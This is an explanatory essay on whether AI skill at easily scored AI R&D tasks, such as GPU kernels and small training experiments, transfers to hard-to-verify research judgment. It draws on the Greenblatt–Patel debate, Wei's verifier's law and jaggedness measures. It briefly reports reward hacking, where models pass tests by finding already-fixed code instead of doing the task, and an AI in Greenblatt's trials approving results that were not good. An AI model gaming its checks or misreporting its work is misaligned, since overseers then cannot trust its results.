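# How AI capabilities transfer across research and development: broad competence or narrow specialisation

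## Research work, feedback and the possible shapes of AI ability

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable, from writing fast code to choosing which experiments to run. AI systems already do part of this work, and forecasters disagree about how evenly their skill will spread to the rest. In the 2026 interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked whether AI R&D is easy enough to check that AI systems could take it over and improve their own successors. Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects systems that are "pretty good at all of the stuff in R&D" and far better than people at a few parts of it. Patel doubts how far skill gained on tasks with a clear score will carry over to work that nobody can score quickly.

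### The work, from fast feedback to slow

A feedback loop is the cycle of trying something, seeing how well it did and trying again. Its length varies greatly within AI R&D. *When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. In it, Toner, Beers and colleagues warned that little data exists on what AI R&D work consists of, and offered a simple way to divide it by job. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, keep it from crashing, fix bugs and look for efficiency gains. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide how to allocate computing power.

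Engineers usually learn sooner than scientists whether they were right. The table divides the work into seven subdomains, ordered roughly by how soon feedback arrives. The feedback times are estimates, not measurements.

| Subdomain | A concrete task | What shows whether it worked | Rough length of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels and speed optimisation | Rewrite the small program (the kernel) that multiplies matrices on a graphics chip so that it runs faster with the same output | A timer, and a comparison with a slow but correct version | Seconds to minutes |
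| Debugging | Find a subtle mistake in the code that trains a model | A rerun after the fix | Minutes to hours |
| Small training experiments | Change a tiny language model's design so that it reaches a fixed error level sooner | The training time | Minutes to hours |
| Post-training methods | Try a new way of teaching a model to reason after it has learnt to predict text | Test scores, then users' experience | Hours to weeks |
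| Choosing the next experiment | Decide which test would show why a training run is doing badly | Whether the test settles the question | Days to weeks |
| Decisions on the largest training runs | Fix the data, design and settings for a company's next flagship model | The finished model | Months |
| Choosing research directions | Decide to study how a model's ability grows with its size and its data, as the researchers behind "scaling laws" did | Whether later models gain from the findings | Months to years |

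Small experiments suit automated practice unusually well. Greenblatt's example is a system that trains a model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, on eight graphics chips and repeatedly adjusts the recipe. Partial progress is visible in this work, so someone trying to reach a given error level twice as fast can see when they are halfway, whereas a mathematician looking for a proof often can't tell how close they are.

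The table's rows are less separate than they look. A kernel is quick to test by itself, but in Redwood Research's April 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt pointed out that many optimisations of a full-scale training run need expensive experiments to confirm, partly because some of them change what the model learns as well as how fast it learns. Debugging has a milder form of the same problem. Greenblatt thinks people can demonstrate most bugs cheaply at small scale, though a few show up only when the whole distributed system is running.

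When Patel asked which part of AI R&D is hardest to check, Greenblatt chose decisions about large experiments, because a company gets only a few tries. He mentioned GPT-4.5, a big OpenAI training run that he said people at the company considered a bit of a bust. Feedback on research directions takes even longer, but a small demonstration can sometimes stand in for the final result. Greenblatt thinks researchers could probably have trained GPT-3, from 2020, to reason step by step and got interesting results in mathematics earlier than anyone did. Nobody received feedback on that missed chance at the time, a difficulty peculiar to choosing directions, because an untried direction produces no results.

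### How training on scored tasks works

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. An RL environment is an automatically scored task built for this training. Chris Barber and JS Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describe a typical one. The model receives a software project containing a bug, along with tests that currently fail. It can read and edit files and run code. When it finishes, a grader runs the tests and records a pass or a fail.

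The model learns from comparisons between its attempts at the same task. In simplified form, if it makes *n* attempts with scores r₁ to rₙ, the algorithm pushes it towards attempt *i* in proportion to rᵢ − r̄, the attempt's score minus the group's average. Above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely. If every attempt passes, or every attempt fails, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%.

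These numbers are much of the reason RL tends to be used on easy-to-verify tasks, whose results can be checked easily and reliably. Tests can grade 128 attempts with almost no effort. If each attempt needed an hour of an expert's attention, a single task would take 128 expert hours each time the model practised it. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, even equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to create an RL environment.

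The score also has to be right. Models find ways to pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In a software project, for example, a model may look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Tests also give the same mark to every solution that passes, though some may make better engineering trade-offs than others, as one researcher told Barber and Denain. A language model can grade against a written rubric, which extends RL to more tasks, but the trained model then learns whatever that grader rewards. Where good examples are easier to find than good graders, companies can instead train the model to imitate a successful attempt, which takes one good example and no comparison between attempts.

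Checkability also helps after training. A model that can write its own tests can work against them for days, and a bad decision does little harm if a failing test exposes it the next day. Greenblatt's April post separates three kinds of tasks: those the model can check for itself, those its developers can check during training but the model cannot easily check on the job, and those that are harder to check at all. He thinks the big drop in performance comes between the first kind and the second. If he is right, some of today's unevenness comes from how models work on a task, not only from which tasks they practised, and better training environments would not remove that part.

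### Expensive, slow and contested results

A task is hard to verify when judging its result is expensive or slow, or when people disagree about the judgment. These problems need different remedies.

Some tasks are hard to check only because checking is expensive. A full training run will show whether a new design improves a flagship model, and few people will dispute the result, but each run costs a lot. A company can reduce the cost by training smaller models, which allows more rounds of feedback, or by working out which small runs predict the results of large ones. It still cannot let an AI practise on thousands of flagship runs, so the AI has to learn on cheaper substitutes and apply the skill at full scale.

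The outcome of a slow task becomes clear only after a long delay. A forecast turns out right or wrong, a code base proves easy or hard to maintain, or a research programme succeeds after three years. Developers can collect these outcomes and train on them, but by then many other things have happened, and it is hard to tell which early decision led to the result.

On other questions, such as whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is conceptually sound, experts disagree even when they have all the evidence. More computing power does not produce a grade for these questions, because nobody agrees on what the grade should be. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on handing AI safety research to AI systems, uses "fuzzy" for tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A developer can average out random mistakes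 by using many judges, but RL will teach the model any mistake the judges share. Others use "fuzzy" more loosely. *Benchmarking Real Work* applies it to any task with an unclear goal or a result that is hard to check, which can include tasks that are merely expensive to check.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, adds tasks whose outcome nobody can safely observe. These tasks concern safety research more than capabilities work.

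On this division, decisions about the largest training runs are mainly expensive to check, while choices of research direction are often slow to check and contested. A model that is weak at both could well catch up on training-run decisions first.

### Transfer and three profiles

Whether practice on checkable tasks is enough depends on transfer, which occurs when training on some tasks improves a system's performance on tasks it did not train on. Sometimes the tasks are similar. For example, a developer can plant bugs in small training recipes, train a model to find them, and hope that it will then find bugs in a large one. Small experiments are less similar to judging which large experiment to run, and AI R&D is much less similar to persuading a president, Patel's example. Greenblatt expects transfer within AI R&D to be "pretty good, but not amazing". Patel considers the strength of transfer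 an empirical question and expects an answer in the coming years.

A system's capability profile, which is its level of ability on each kind of task, usually compared with human experts, will show how broadly its abilities transfer. The profile is uniform if the system is equally far ahead of experts, or equally far behind them, in all seven subdomains. Hardly anyone expects this, and it serves mainly as a reference point. In a broad profile with peaks, which Greenblatt predicts, the system matches good researchers at choosing experiments and planning big runs, and far outperforms them at writing kernels and all other tasks with short feedback loops. A savant profile has the same peaks but little ability elsewhere. Such a system could write kernels better than any human but couldn't be trusted to decide what to train next, so people would still have to make those decisions, however fast the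 rest of the work became.

### Measuring unevenness and length

The usual word for unevenness is jaggedness: expert results on some tasks beside failure on others that people find easy. It became current after a 2023 study of knowledge workers, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that the line between tasks AI could and could not do did not follow how hard the tasks seemed to people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind preprint from January, turned the idea into a number. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

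z = (x − μ) / σ

They cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one freakish result does not swamp the others. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped values across all N tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives J = 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, both above it, so J fell to 0.91. Two tests are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues present the figures only to illustrate the method. People are uneven as well, so the method compares models with human scores. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth, and so does one that is worse than people by the same margin at everything.

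That last property is a limitation for the dispute about AI R&D. If a model scores three standard deviations above experts in kernels, debugging and small experiments, and level with them in the other four subdomains, its index is about 1.5. If every score were two standard deviations lower, the model would be modestly ahead in three subdomains and badly behind in four, but its index would still be about 1.5. Telling a broad system from a lopsided one therefore requires the levels of the scores as well as their spread. The cap on scores also removes information, since a system vastly better than any human at kernels gets the same 3 as one that is merely excellent.

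Another measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time skilled people need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For OpenAI's o3 it was about 110 minutes, measured in the time people needed rather than the time o3 took. The horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas than on METR's own set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue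 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

Neither measure can show transfer, though people often treat a jagged profile as evidence against it. How uneven a model's abilities are compared with humans' is a separate question from whether training on one task improves another. Training on kernels might improve a model at everything but most at kernels, which would be strong transfer with a jagged profile. Or a company might build separate environments for all seven subdomains and get a smooth profile with no transfer. Some researchers read scores that rise together from one model to the next as a sign of a single general factor, but either transfer or separate training could produce this pattern, because companies add data, computing power and environments of many kinds at once. A direct test requires training a model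 on some tasks, keeping others out of its training, and comparing its results on the held-out tasks with those of the same model without the extra training.

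## The case for broad competence with superhuman peaks

Greenblatt offers no controlled test of that kind for AI R&D. He bases his case for a broad profile with peaks on the nature of AI research and supports it with his impressions of current models. He thinks companies can train AI systems directly on small pieces of AI R&D, and that the trial and error this training teaches works well in machine learning. He also thinks the skill will carry over to larger and slower work, and most of the disagreement is about this claim.

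### Practising on small pieces of AI research

In a conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt proposed practice tasks that go well beyond training one tiny language model faster. In some, a system trains models that classify images or generate video. In others, it implements a research idea it is given. Each task runs on a few chips and ends in a score, so a company can produce them in bulk. Greenblatt presumes that companies already do some of this, but he did not claim to know how much.

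For some of its practice, a system could briefly adjust much bigger existing models and run a handful of experiments at full size. In his April post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt added that the experiments a system launches during training can cost many times more than running the system. Without some expensive practice, a system would learn little about spending a large budget well.

A company can also use the system's real work for training. If the system tests a new post-training method that turns out to be excellent, the company can reinforce the steps that led to it, or rebuild the experiment as an RL environment for later models. This works best when the result is clear and arrives soon.

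All of this requires a large supply of sound environments. Patel suspects that a shortage of human experts limits that supply, while Greenblatt thinks AI systems can build many of the environments once people know what they want. Greenblatt was more guarded in April, when he wrote that building environments might or might not be easy to check. He said it is hard to verify that an environment is reasonable, and he did not know how much harm would follow if a fairly large share were badly flawed. The supply of checkable practice may therefore depend on work that is hard to check.

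### Why machine learning may suit hill climbing

Hill climbing means making a change, keeping it if the measured result improves, then trying another. It works when partial progress is visible, and it works better when improvements combine. Greenblatt says that machine learning improvements usually do, with little interference, though he allows that this depends on the details. If one change cuts training time by 10% and an unrelated change cuts it by 20%, a recipe with both should need about 28% less time. Many copies of an AI system could therefore search separately and pool their findings, whereas combining partial proofs of a theorem rarely produces a complete one.

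He also considers machine learning shallow compared with mathematics. Some mathematics depends on abstractions that are hard to find and hard to understand. Group theory, the general study of symmetry, is an example, and Greenblatt ranks its founding among the greatest achievements in mathematics. He thinks the biggest ideas in machine learning are much simpler, and that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly. When Patel objected that the easy ideas may run out by 2030, Greenblatt answered that later progress would still depend more on complicated infrastructure and good intuitions about experiments than on deep insight.

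If deep insight matters less, as Greenblatt suggests, then research taste in small matters counts for more. This means knowing which training methods will probably work, or how to choose settings that nobody has tested. Greenblatt thinks such details are a large part of why researchers took so long to teach models to reason step by step, and he says current systems lack this kind of taste. Hill climbing can make up for some of that, but only when each attempt takes few resources.

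The account of AI progress in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, supports Greenblatt's description of the field. They count the Transformer, the architecture behind today's leading models, among a few major ideas that arrived years apart. Between such ideas, they write, researchers mostly enlarge something, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is now very good at that routine. But they do not estimate how much progress came from the rare ideas, and a system that only did the routine work well would still depend on someone else for those ideas.

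### What current models show

Greenblatt expects future systems to be good scientists in general, without a "hyper-specialized savant-type vibe". He already sees a weaker form of this breadth in current models. He says they can match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but that mediocre researchers are not much help. He also says the models' taste and intuition are improving and are already better than worthless.

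His broadest evidence is the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) to Anthropic's Mythos 5 (2026). He struggles to name any hard-to-verify domain in which the improvement was not large, or any cognitive task people do on which AI systems have not improved at all. He does not claim that Mythos equals the best people in these domains, and says it may be significantly worse than a typical professional at parts of a job.

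This is good evidence against the most extreme savant profile, but weaker evidence of transfer, because much else changed in those three years. Essays, for instance, could have improved because of larger models, better data and training on human ratings, even if practice at coding didn't help. The comparison also doesn't show whether the gap between the peaks and the rest has narrowed, since every ability can improve while the gap widens.

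Greenblatt has a more specific reason for believing in transfer. He bets that a random sample of Mythos's training environments would look very different from the tasks people give it, and he credits a mixture of transfer and a small amount of training on realistic tasks with bridging the difference. This is a plausible guess about private data. It mainly supports transfer between similar tasks, such as from artificial coding exercises to real coding, rather than to more distant ones, such as deciding which experiment deserves a month of a company's computing power.

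Greenblatt regards mathematics as an encouraging precedent. Models that practised on checkable problems can now prove interesting conjectures by connecting ideas, and sometimes they find a new way of looking at a problem. Patel points out that they have produced nothing like a new field. Greenblatt sees a continuum between these achievements and creating a new field, and thinks models are still advancing along it. If machine learning is as shallow as he believes, AI research will need fewer advances of the field-creating kind than mathematics does.

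He is least confident about decisions on large experiments, which he considers the hardest work to check. He says systems might struggle most there, but he expects varied training to produce enough transfer for them to become good at this too.

### Easily checked software and everything else

In the April post, Greenblatt made separate forecasts for different kinds of work. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no ideas beyond those already on the internet, he estimated that publicly available models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026. He expected this to grow to years or decades by the end of the year. At 90% success he expected a horizon of only hours or days, mostly because some tasks are much harder for a model than others.

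He attributed the long horizons to the ability to recover from errors. A system that keeps finding and fixing its mistakes has no natural limit on how long a task it can finish, so beyond some point each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the one before. On easily checked software, tests expose the mistakes, so the system reaches that point sooner.

Greenblatt also ran his own trials, using a program he had written to coordinate the AI system's work. The table gives his estimates of how long a person would have needed to do what the system achieved.

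| Work | Human time matched | Main weaknesses he saw |
|---|---|---|
| Two very large software projects, each worth roughly 3 to 30 years of one person's work | About 3 to 12 months of useful work | Low code quality, poor priorities, a tendency to stop early |
| One hard but easily checked AI R&D task, improving something already well optimised | A few days to a little over a week | Few good ideas, too much minor tweaking, wasteful use of resources |
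| Small, fairly straightforward safety research projects | A day to a few weeks | Poor choices, and approval of results that were not good |

The results match the pattern he forecast, with far more progress on software than on research. But they are one person's judgments, and he kept the exact software and AI R&D tasks private. The system did much worse on the AI R&D task than on the software projects, even though the AI R&D task was easy to check. Earlier researchers had already found the obvious improvements, and easy checking did not make up for a shortage of good ideas.

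These observations, along with stronger models than he had expected and a coming increase in training computing power, led Greenblatt to raise his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little below 30%. In a footnote, he gave a 30% chance that by the same date a leading company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. He gave perhaps 26% to full automation, defined as the point at which firing them would slow progress by only about 5%. He described these guesses as unstable.

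Success on easily checked software tasks is indirect evidence for broad competence. Greenblatt reasoned that these tasks seem hard, so doing them suggests greater general ability and a more powerful training method than he had assumed. But the result also made models look more uneven than he had predicted. He had expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's set, but later estimated it at 20 times. He put the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a half or a third of the METR figure. Together, his estimates make the horizon on easily checked software tasks some 40 to 60 times as long as on randomly chosen tasks at AI companies.

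By his own account, little of today's AI R&D counts as easily checked software. The parts he included were writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise description, building well-specified internal tools, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Most research at AI companies needs either expensive tests or judgment to propose the idea, set up the experiment or interpret the result.

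He wrote that AI systems have quite bad taste in many domains and that their taste is improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. He suggested that taste comes mostly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, or from RL in the domain concerned, because taste "doesn't currently generalize that well between domains". He thought pretraining was advancing perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole, although it might speed up in 2026.

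That is in tension with the optimism about transfer he expressed to Patel that summer. The two positions are compatible if AI R&D counts as a single domain, since companies can train heavily on it and taste would then need to transfer only within it. But the dispute is about whether writing kernels and planning large experiments belong to one domain in this sense.

### What a superhuman researcher would need

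A related argument, which begins with the definition of the goal, arose in a discussion of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario forecasting how AI might automate AI research. One of its milestones is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the job of the best human researcher faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that building a model involves many different activities, from cleaning data to judging the quality of answers, and that the hardest to automate would hold back the rest. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole.

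Greenblatt, who did not write the scenario, replied that Newman had read the milestone too narrowly. He said a system would have to beat people at "basically everything except vision" to meet it. He later softened this to competing with the best human experts at nearly everything and surpassing them at the central work of AI R&D. Newman's follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, quotes the exchange and confirms that the comment was Greenblatt's.

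The argument rests more on basic abilities than on specialised knowledge. Greenblatt thinks a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to match people at most underlying cognitive tasks, including learning from little experience, and could then pick up most other skills quickly. Newman asked whether such a system would also need to be a superb creative writer to improve the writing of later models. Greenblatt doubted it, since human researchers improve models' writing without being great writers, and he thought existing internet text could supply the necessary data.

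If a superhuman AI researcher needs general ability by definition, then a narrow system will never qualify, however good its kernels are. But this argument doesn't show that training on checkable tasks will produce a system that does qualify. Someone who expects savants can accept the argument and conclude that the milestone is further away. Newman drew roughly that conclusion. He withdrew his objection about the effects of reaching the milestone, said he might now expect it to take longer to reach, and named progress on messy, hard-to-verify tasks as a remaining crux.

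Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave Newman a reason to expect more even progress. He argued that the result of a coding task that takes a person months may be checkable, but the intermediate steps often aren't, so training on it resembles training on work nobody can grade. By that logic, AI should not automate long coding projects much sooner than vaguer skills. Greenblatt's later observations count against this for well-specified software, where AI systems can write tests for the intermediate steps, but not for long projects with vague goals, which Lifland thought were common. Lifland also suspected that research taste is fairly general across domains, which fits poorly with Greenblatt's experience in April.

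### Research taste as one more skill

Anthropic offers a simpler reason to expect the gap to close. Favaro and Clark suggest that research taste might be "just another AI capability" that systems lack for a time and then acquire. They point out that models were once bad at explaining why a joke is funny, inferring what other people believe, and solving riddles about language. They also cite early signs that Claude is getting better at choosing the next step in a research session, but describe that evidence as narrow.

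Models have overcome these weaknesses, so anyone should be cautious about declaring a skill permanently out of reach. But a list of past weaknesses leaves out the ones models still have, so it can't show how often such gaps close. Research taste also takes longer to judge and is less well documented than the skills in these examples. A reader can judge an explanation of a joke in seconds, and the internet is full of explanations. A decision about a research programme may take a year to judge, and researchers seldom write down the alternatives they rejected.

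In one of Favaro and Clark's three scenarios, progress stalls, perhaps because more data and computing power cannot supply the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Further progress would then require a new idea, such as a different architecture. They think a stall is unlikely because every ability Anthropic can measure, including less tangible ones such as code quality, has so far followed the same curve. But taste in choosing research directions is among the hardest abilities to measure, so that record provides limited reassurance.

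### Where a failure of transfer would break the argument

Much of what Greenblatt describes is already visible. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI systems automate significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. Nobody has yet observed the other steps Greenblatt predicts, which are that systems will match good researchers at choosing experiments and will make sound decisions about the largest runs.

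Evidence that AI is speeding up research does not settle those predictions. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that estimate from the public version. Even if the estimate is right, skilled people directing a system with uneven abilities could produce such a gain, and progress on well-specified tasks is weak evidence of progress on other kinds of task.

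The argument could fail if small-scale results do not hold at large scale. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one and scored far higher than two human researchers on the chosen metric. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may still have been excellent experimenters, but if many findings behave this way, practice on small models will produce systems that are very good at making discoveries that companies can't use.

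It could also fail because the skill doesn't transfer beyond what was practised, which would produce the savant profile. A partial failure would matter less, because companies could rely more on small models, as Greenblatt says they already do to some extent, and accept somewhat worse performance.

If companies instead achieved breadth by building separate environments for each subdomain, Greenblatt's forecast of the profile would be right for the wrong reason. The subdomains with the most expensive or contested scores would then improve last, and progress on them would depend on finding ways to grade the work. Poor transfer beyond R&D, to politics or running a business, would barely weaken this part of his case, since that part concerns AI research.

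Greenblatt thinks companies could detect some failures early by keeping certain tasks out of training and by watching how a system performs over several days in unfamiliar settings. These checks are least informative about the largest training runs, because those runs involve few decisions and each takes a long time to judge.

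## The case that AI ability follows practice and feedback

Greenblatt's forecast depends on skill carrying over from scored practice to work that nobody can score quickly. His opponents doubt that it will carry far. They think AI systems become good at tasks they can practise with reliable feedback, and gain other abilities later, when somebody finds a way to provide that feedback. They disagree about which tasks lack it, and few of them expect a pure savant.

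### Verifier's law

The most compact version comes from Wei, an AI researcher, who begins with the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to check. For other tasks the reverse holds: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

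- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the check ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

These properties matter because a neural network learns through many small adjustments, and it learns most when each one is based on a clear signal.

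Wei does not apply the law to AI R&D, but the properties he describes give a fairly clear ranking of its subdomains. The entries below are rough judgments.

| Subdomain | How it fares on the five properties | What the law implies |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | Has all five | Far beyond experts, and early |
| Small training experiments | Clear, continuous score; minutes or hours per check; some random variation between runs | Far beyond experts, somewhat later |
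| Debugging | Clear answer when developers plant the bug themselves; usually pass or fail | Strong, except on bugs that appear only at full scale |
| Post-training methods | Quick test scores that track usefulness loosely | Fast gains on tests, slower gains for users |
| Choosing the next experiment | No result for the experiments nobody ran | Slow progress |
| Decisions on the largest training runs | Clear outcome, but months per check and many decisions behind each result | Very slow progress |
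| Choosing research directions | Lacks nearly all five | Slowest of all |

Wei's evidence for the law is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years are easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them. He also notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because it leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. The law is more convincing as a description of how RL works.

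The law also leaves out transfer. Wei describes how easy it is to train a system on a task directly, so Greenblatt could accept the law and still expect practice on kernels and small experiments to improve a system's judgment about large experiments. The law implies a savant profile only if we also assume that a system's skill extends little beyond what it practised.

The ranking can also change, because people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or thorough tests for a program. A company could do something similar for the choice of experiments by grading a model's predictions of past experiments with known results. This would give the model something to practise on, though predicting results is only a substitute for choosing experiments well.

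Wei's main example, AlphaEvolve, shows most clearly how the savant profile could arise. This Google system proposes many solutions to a problem, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. One good answer to an unsolved problem is valuable by itself, so developers need not worry, as they normally would, about whether the system can handle problems it did not train on. A company could get superhuman results on many AI R&D problems this way without any of the skill carrying over to the next problem.

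### Expert judgment as training data

Patel focuses more on where the training signal comes from. In the August 2026 Dwarkesh interview, he argued that much of the progress since GPT-3 rests on a data industry worth ten billion dollars or more, which collects experts' judgment field by field and turns it into RL environments and worked examples for models to imitate. He thinks it would have been very difficult in 2022 to make GPT-3.5 a better programmer without human experts. He expects the same difficulty in teaching models to run a company or a chip factory, for which nobody has built the equivalent of the coding environments.

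Greenblatt thinks environments have improved since 2024 mainly because of AI labour and developers' better idea of what to build, not because of extra experts. He thinks cutting expert data to a quarter of its present volume would not make a huge difference.

Patel argued that the leading developers value RL environments highly, citing a price Business Insider had just reported: Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a company that makes them. Greenblatt answered that developers spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing power as on data, though he was unsure of the figure and said it varies between companies. Patel replied that oil makes up only about 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. He also thought developers spend more on computing power partly because it is easier to buy more of it. Greenblatt accepted the point about oil but said it weakened Patel's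 own use of prices to show what drives progress.

Greenblatt's ratios and the oil comparison concern different changes in the amount of data. If a company spends its money where it helps most, an input's share of the budget shows roughly how much a small increase in that input would improve the result. At Greenblatt's ratios, data takes between 5% and 9% of the combined budget, so 10% more data should improve the result by somewhat less than 1%. This calculation does not cover removing the data altogether, which is what the oil comparison is about. It also understates the value of data if, as Patel suspects, companies would gladly buy more good data but cannot find it.

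Greenblatt suggested a comparison that would come closer to settling the matter. One team would train a model with today's methods, internet data and very little help from experts, while another would use 2024 methods and a huge amount of expert data. He expects the first team to do quite well. Patel is running a different experiment with a college student, Jerry Han. They train some models on 2026 data with recipes from different years, and others with today's recipe on data from different years. Greenblatt warned that "data" here covers both web datasets and material that companies pay experts to write. Web datasets have improved mostly because researchers learnt how to filter them, which takes graphics chips and patience, and hardly at all because of paid expert writing. So even if the experiment shows that newer data matters a great deal, Patel's claim about experts will still be open.

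Even if Patel is right about experts in general, his argument is weakest for AI R&D, because an AI company already employs the experts whose judgment it needs. It can record their work, ask them which experiment they would run and why, and build training environments from the answers. Law firms and chip factories have no obligation to give it the same help.

### Counterexamples and new theories

Patel also doubts that success on checkable problems leads to new ideas. He was struck by how quickly AI systems have advanced in mathematics, but noticed that the impressive results were specific and verifiable, such as a counterexample to a well-known conjecture. He had not seen a system come up with anything like topology, the study of which properties of a shape stay the same when it is stretched or bent.

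For someone training an AI, finding a counterexample is a different kind of achievement from developing a theory. A counterexample is a single case that disproves a general claim, and other people can check it once it is written down. A theory is a new way of describing a whole class of problems, and its value shows only in what people later do with it. Patel thinks AI research contains both kinds of achievement. To find scaling laws, researchers had to think carefully about how a model's size and its data should grow together, then work out which investigations would show it. There was a reward, since the finding made GPT-4 a better model, but it came only after a long delay and a lot of computing.

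As part of his case for broad competence, Greenblatt replies that AI systems already produce small new theories and that machine learning is shallow anyway. This is a good reply to the claim that systems cannot have any new ideas, but it is weaker on scaling laws, because an idea that is easy to explain afterwards may still have been hard to think of.

Patel noted that many researchers were already trying to make models reason in 2022. He asked why, if breakthroughs depended mainly on intelligence, this one had to wait for so much more computing power. Greenblatt answered that bugs slowed researchers down and that plentiful computing power makes up for badly chosen settings. If that is right, researchers mostly lacked careful execution, which RL can teach, and the counterexample argument would apply to a smaller part of AI research than of mathematics. But a single episode can't show how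 often researchers lacked the idea itself.

### The Goodhart Singularity

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (7 May 2026) gives the fullest argument that AI ability follows practice, though Reed warns that some of its claims are bombastic. He argues against the belief that once AI systems automate AI R&D, superintelligence in every other field will follow quickly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. Reed thinks an AI system that improves itself inside a datacentre would keep scoring higher on its tests while gaining little ability that holds up outside.

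He starts from the premise that nobody gets good at most things without practice. He points out that AI can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but is not close to being able to practise law. He also cites Mechanize's description of its work, in which one engineer spends a week on an environment that corrects one observed failure. He writes that if RL taught more general skills than this suggests, AI companies should have demonstrated it by now.

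He then argues that the companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. The internet is full of advice and commentary about negotiating, selling or managing, but it holds few records of people doing these things step by step. Code is the exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Training a model on the advice is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Claude, for instance, writes compellingly about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

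Reed thinks better sample efficiency, meaning learning more from each example, doesn't help because most tasks have almost no relevant examples. He also doubts that the industry has improved sample efficiency much, citing Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who trace most of the gains in ability per unit of computing to better data. That finding also fits Greenblatt's view. He would count much of the improvement in data as research, since AI systems can run experiments to find out which web pages make good training data.

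Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't fill the gap. The first is that an AI system can't tell whether it is improving at a task without access to the real task. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. The second reason, which he calls more speculative, resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument about markets. Customers reveal whether they want a product only when somebody offers it to them, so before then the information does not exist for a simulator to reproduce. Reed concludes that superintelligence in most fields outside coding will have to wait for AI companies to deploy their systems throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

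The argument depends mostly on the premise about practice. The other premises show, at best, that practice on the real task is scarce. This scarcity matters a great deal if a system has to practise negotiating to learn how to do it, but much less if it can learn most of what it needs from other work.

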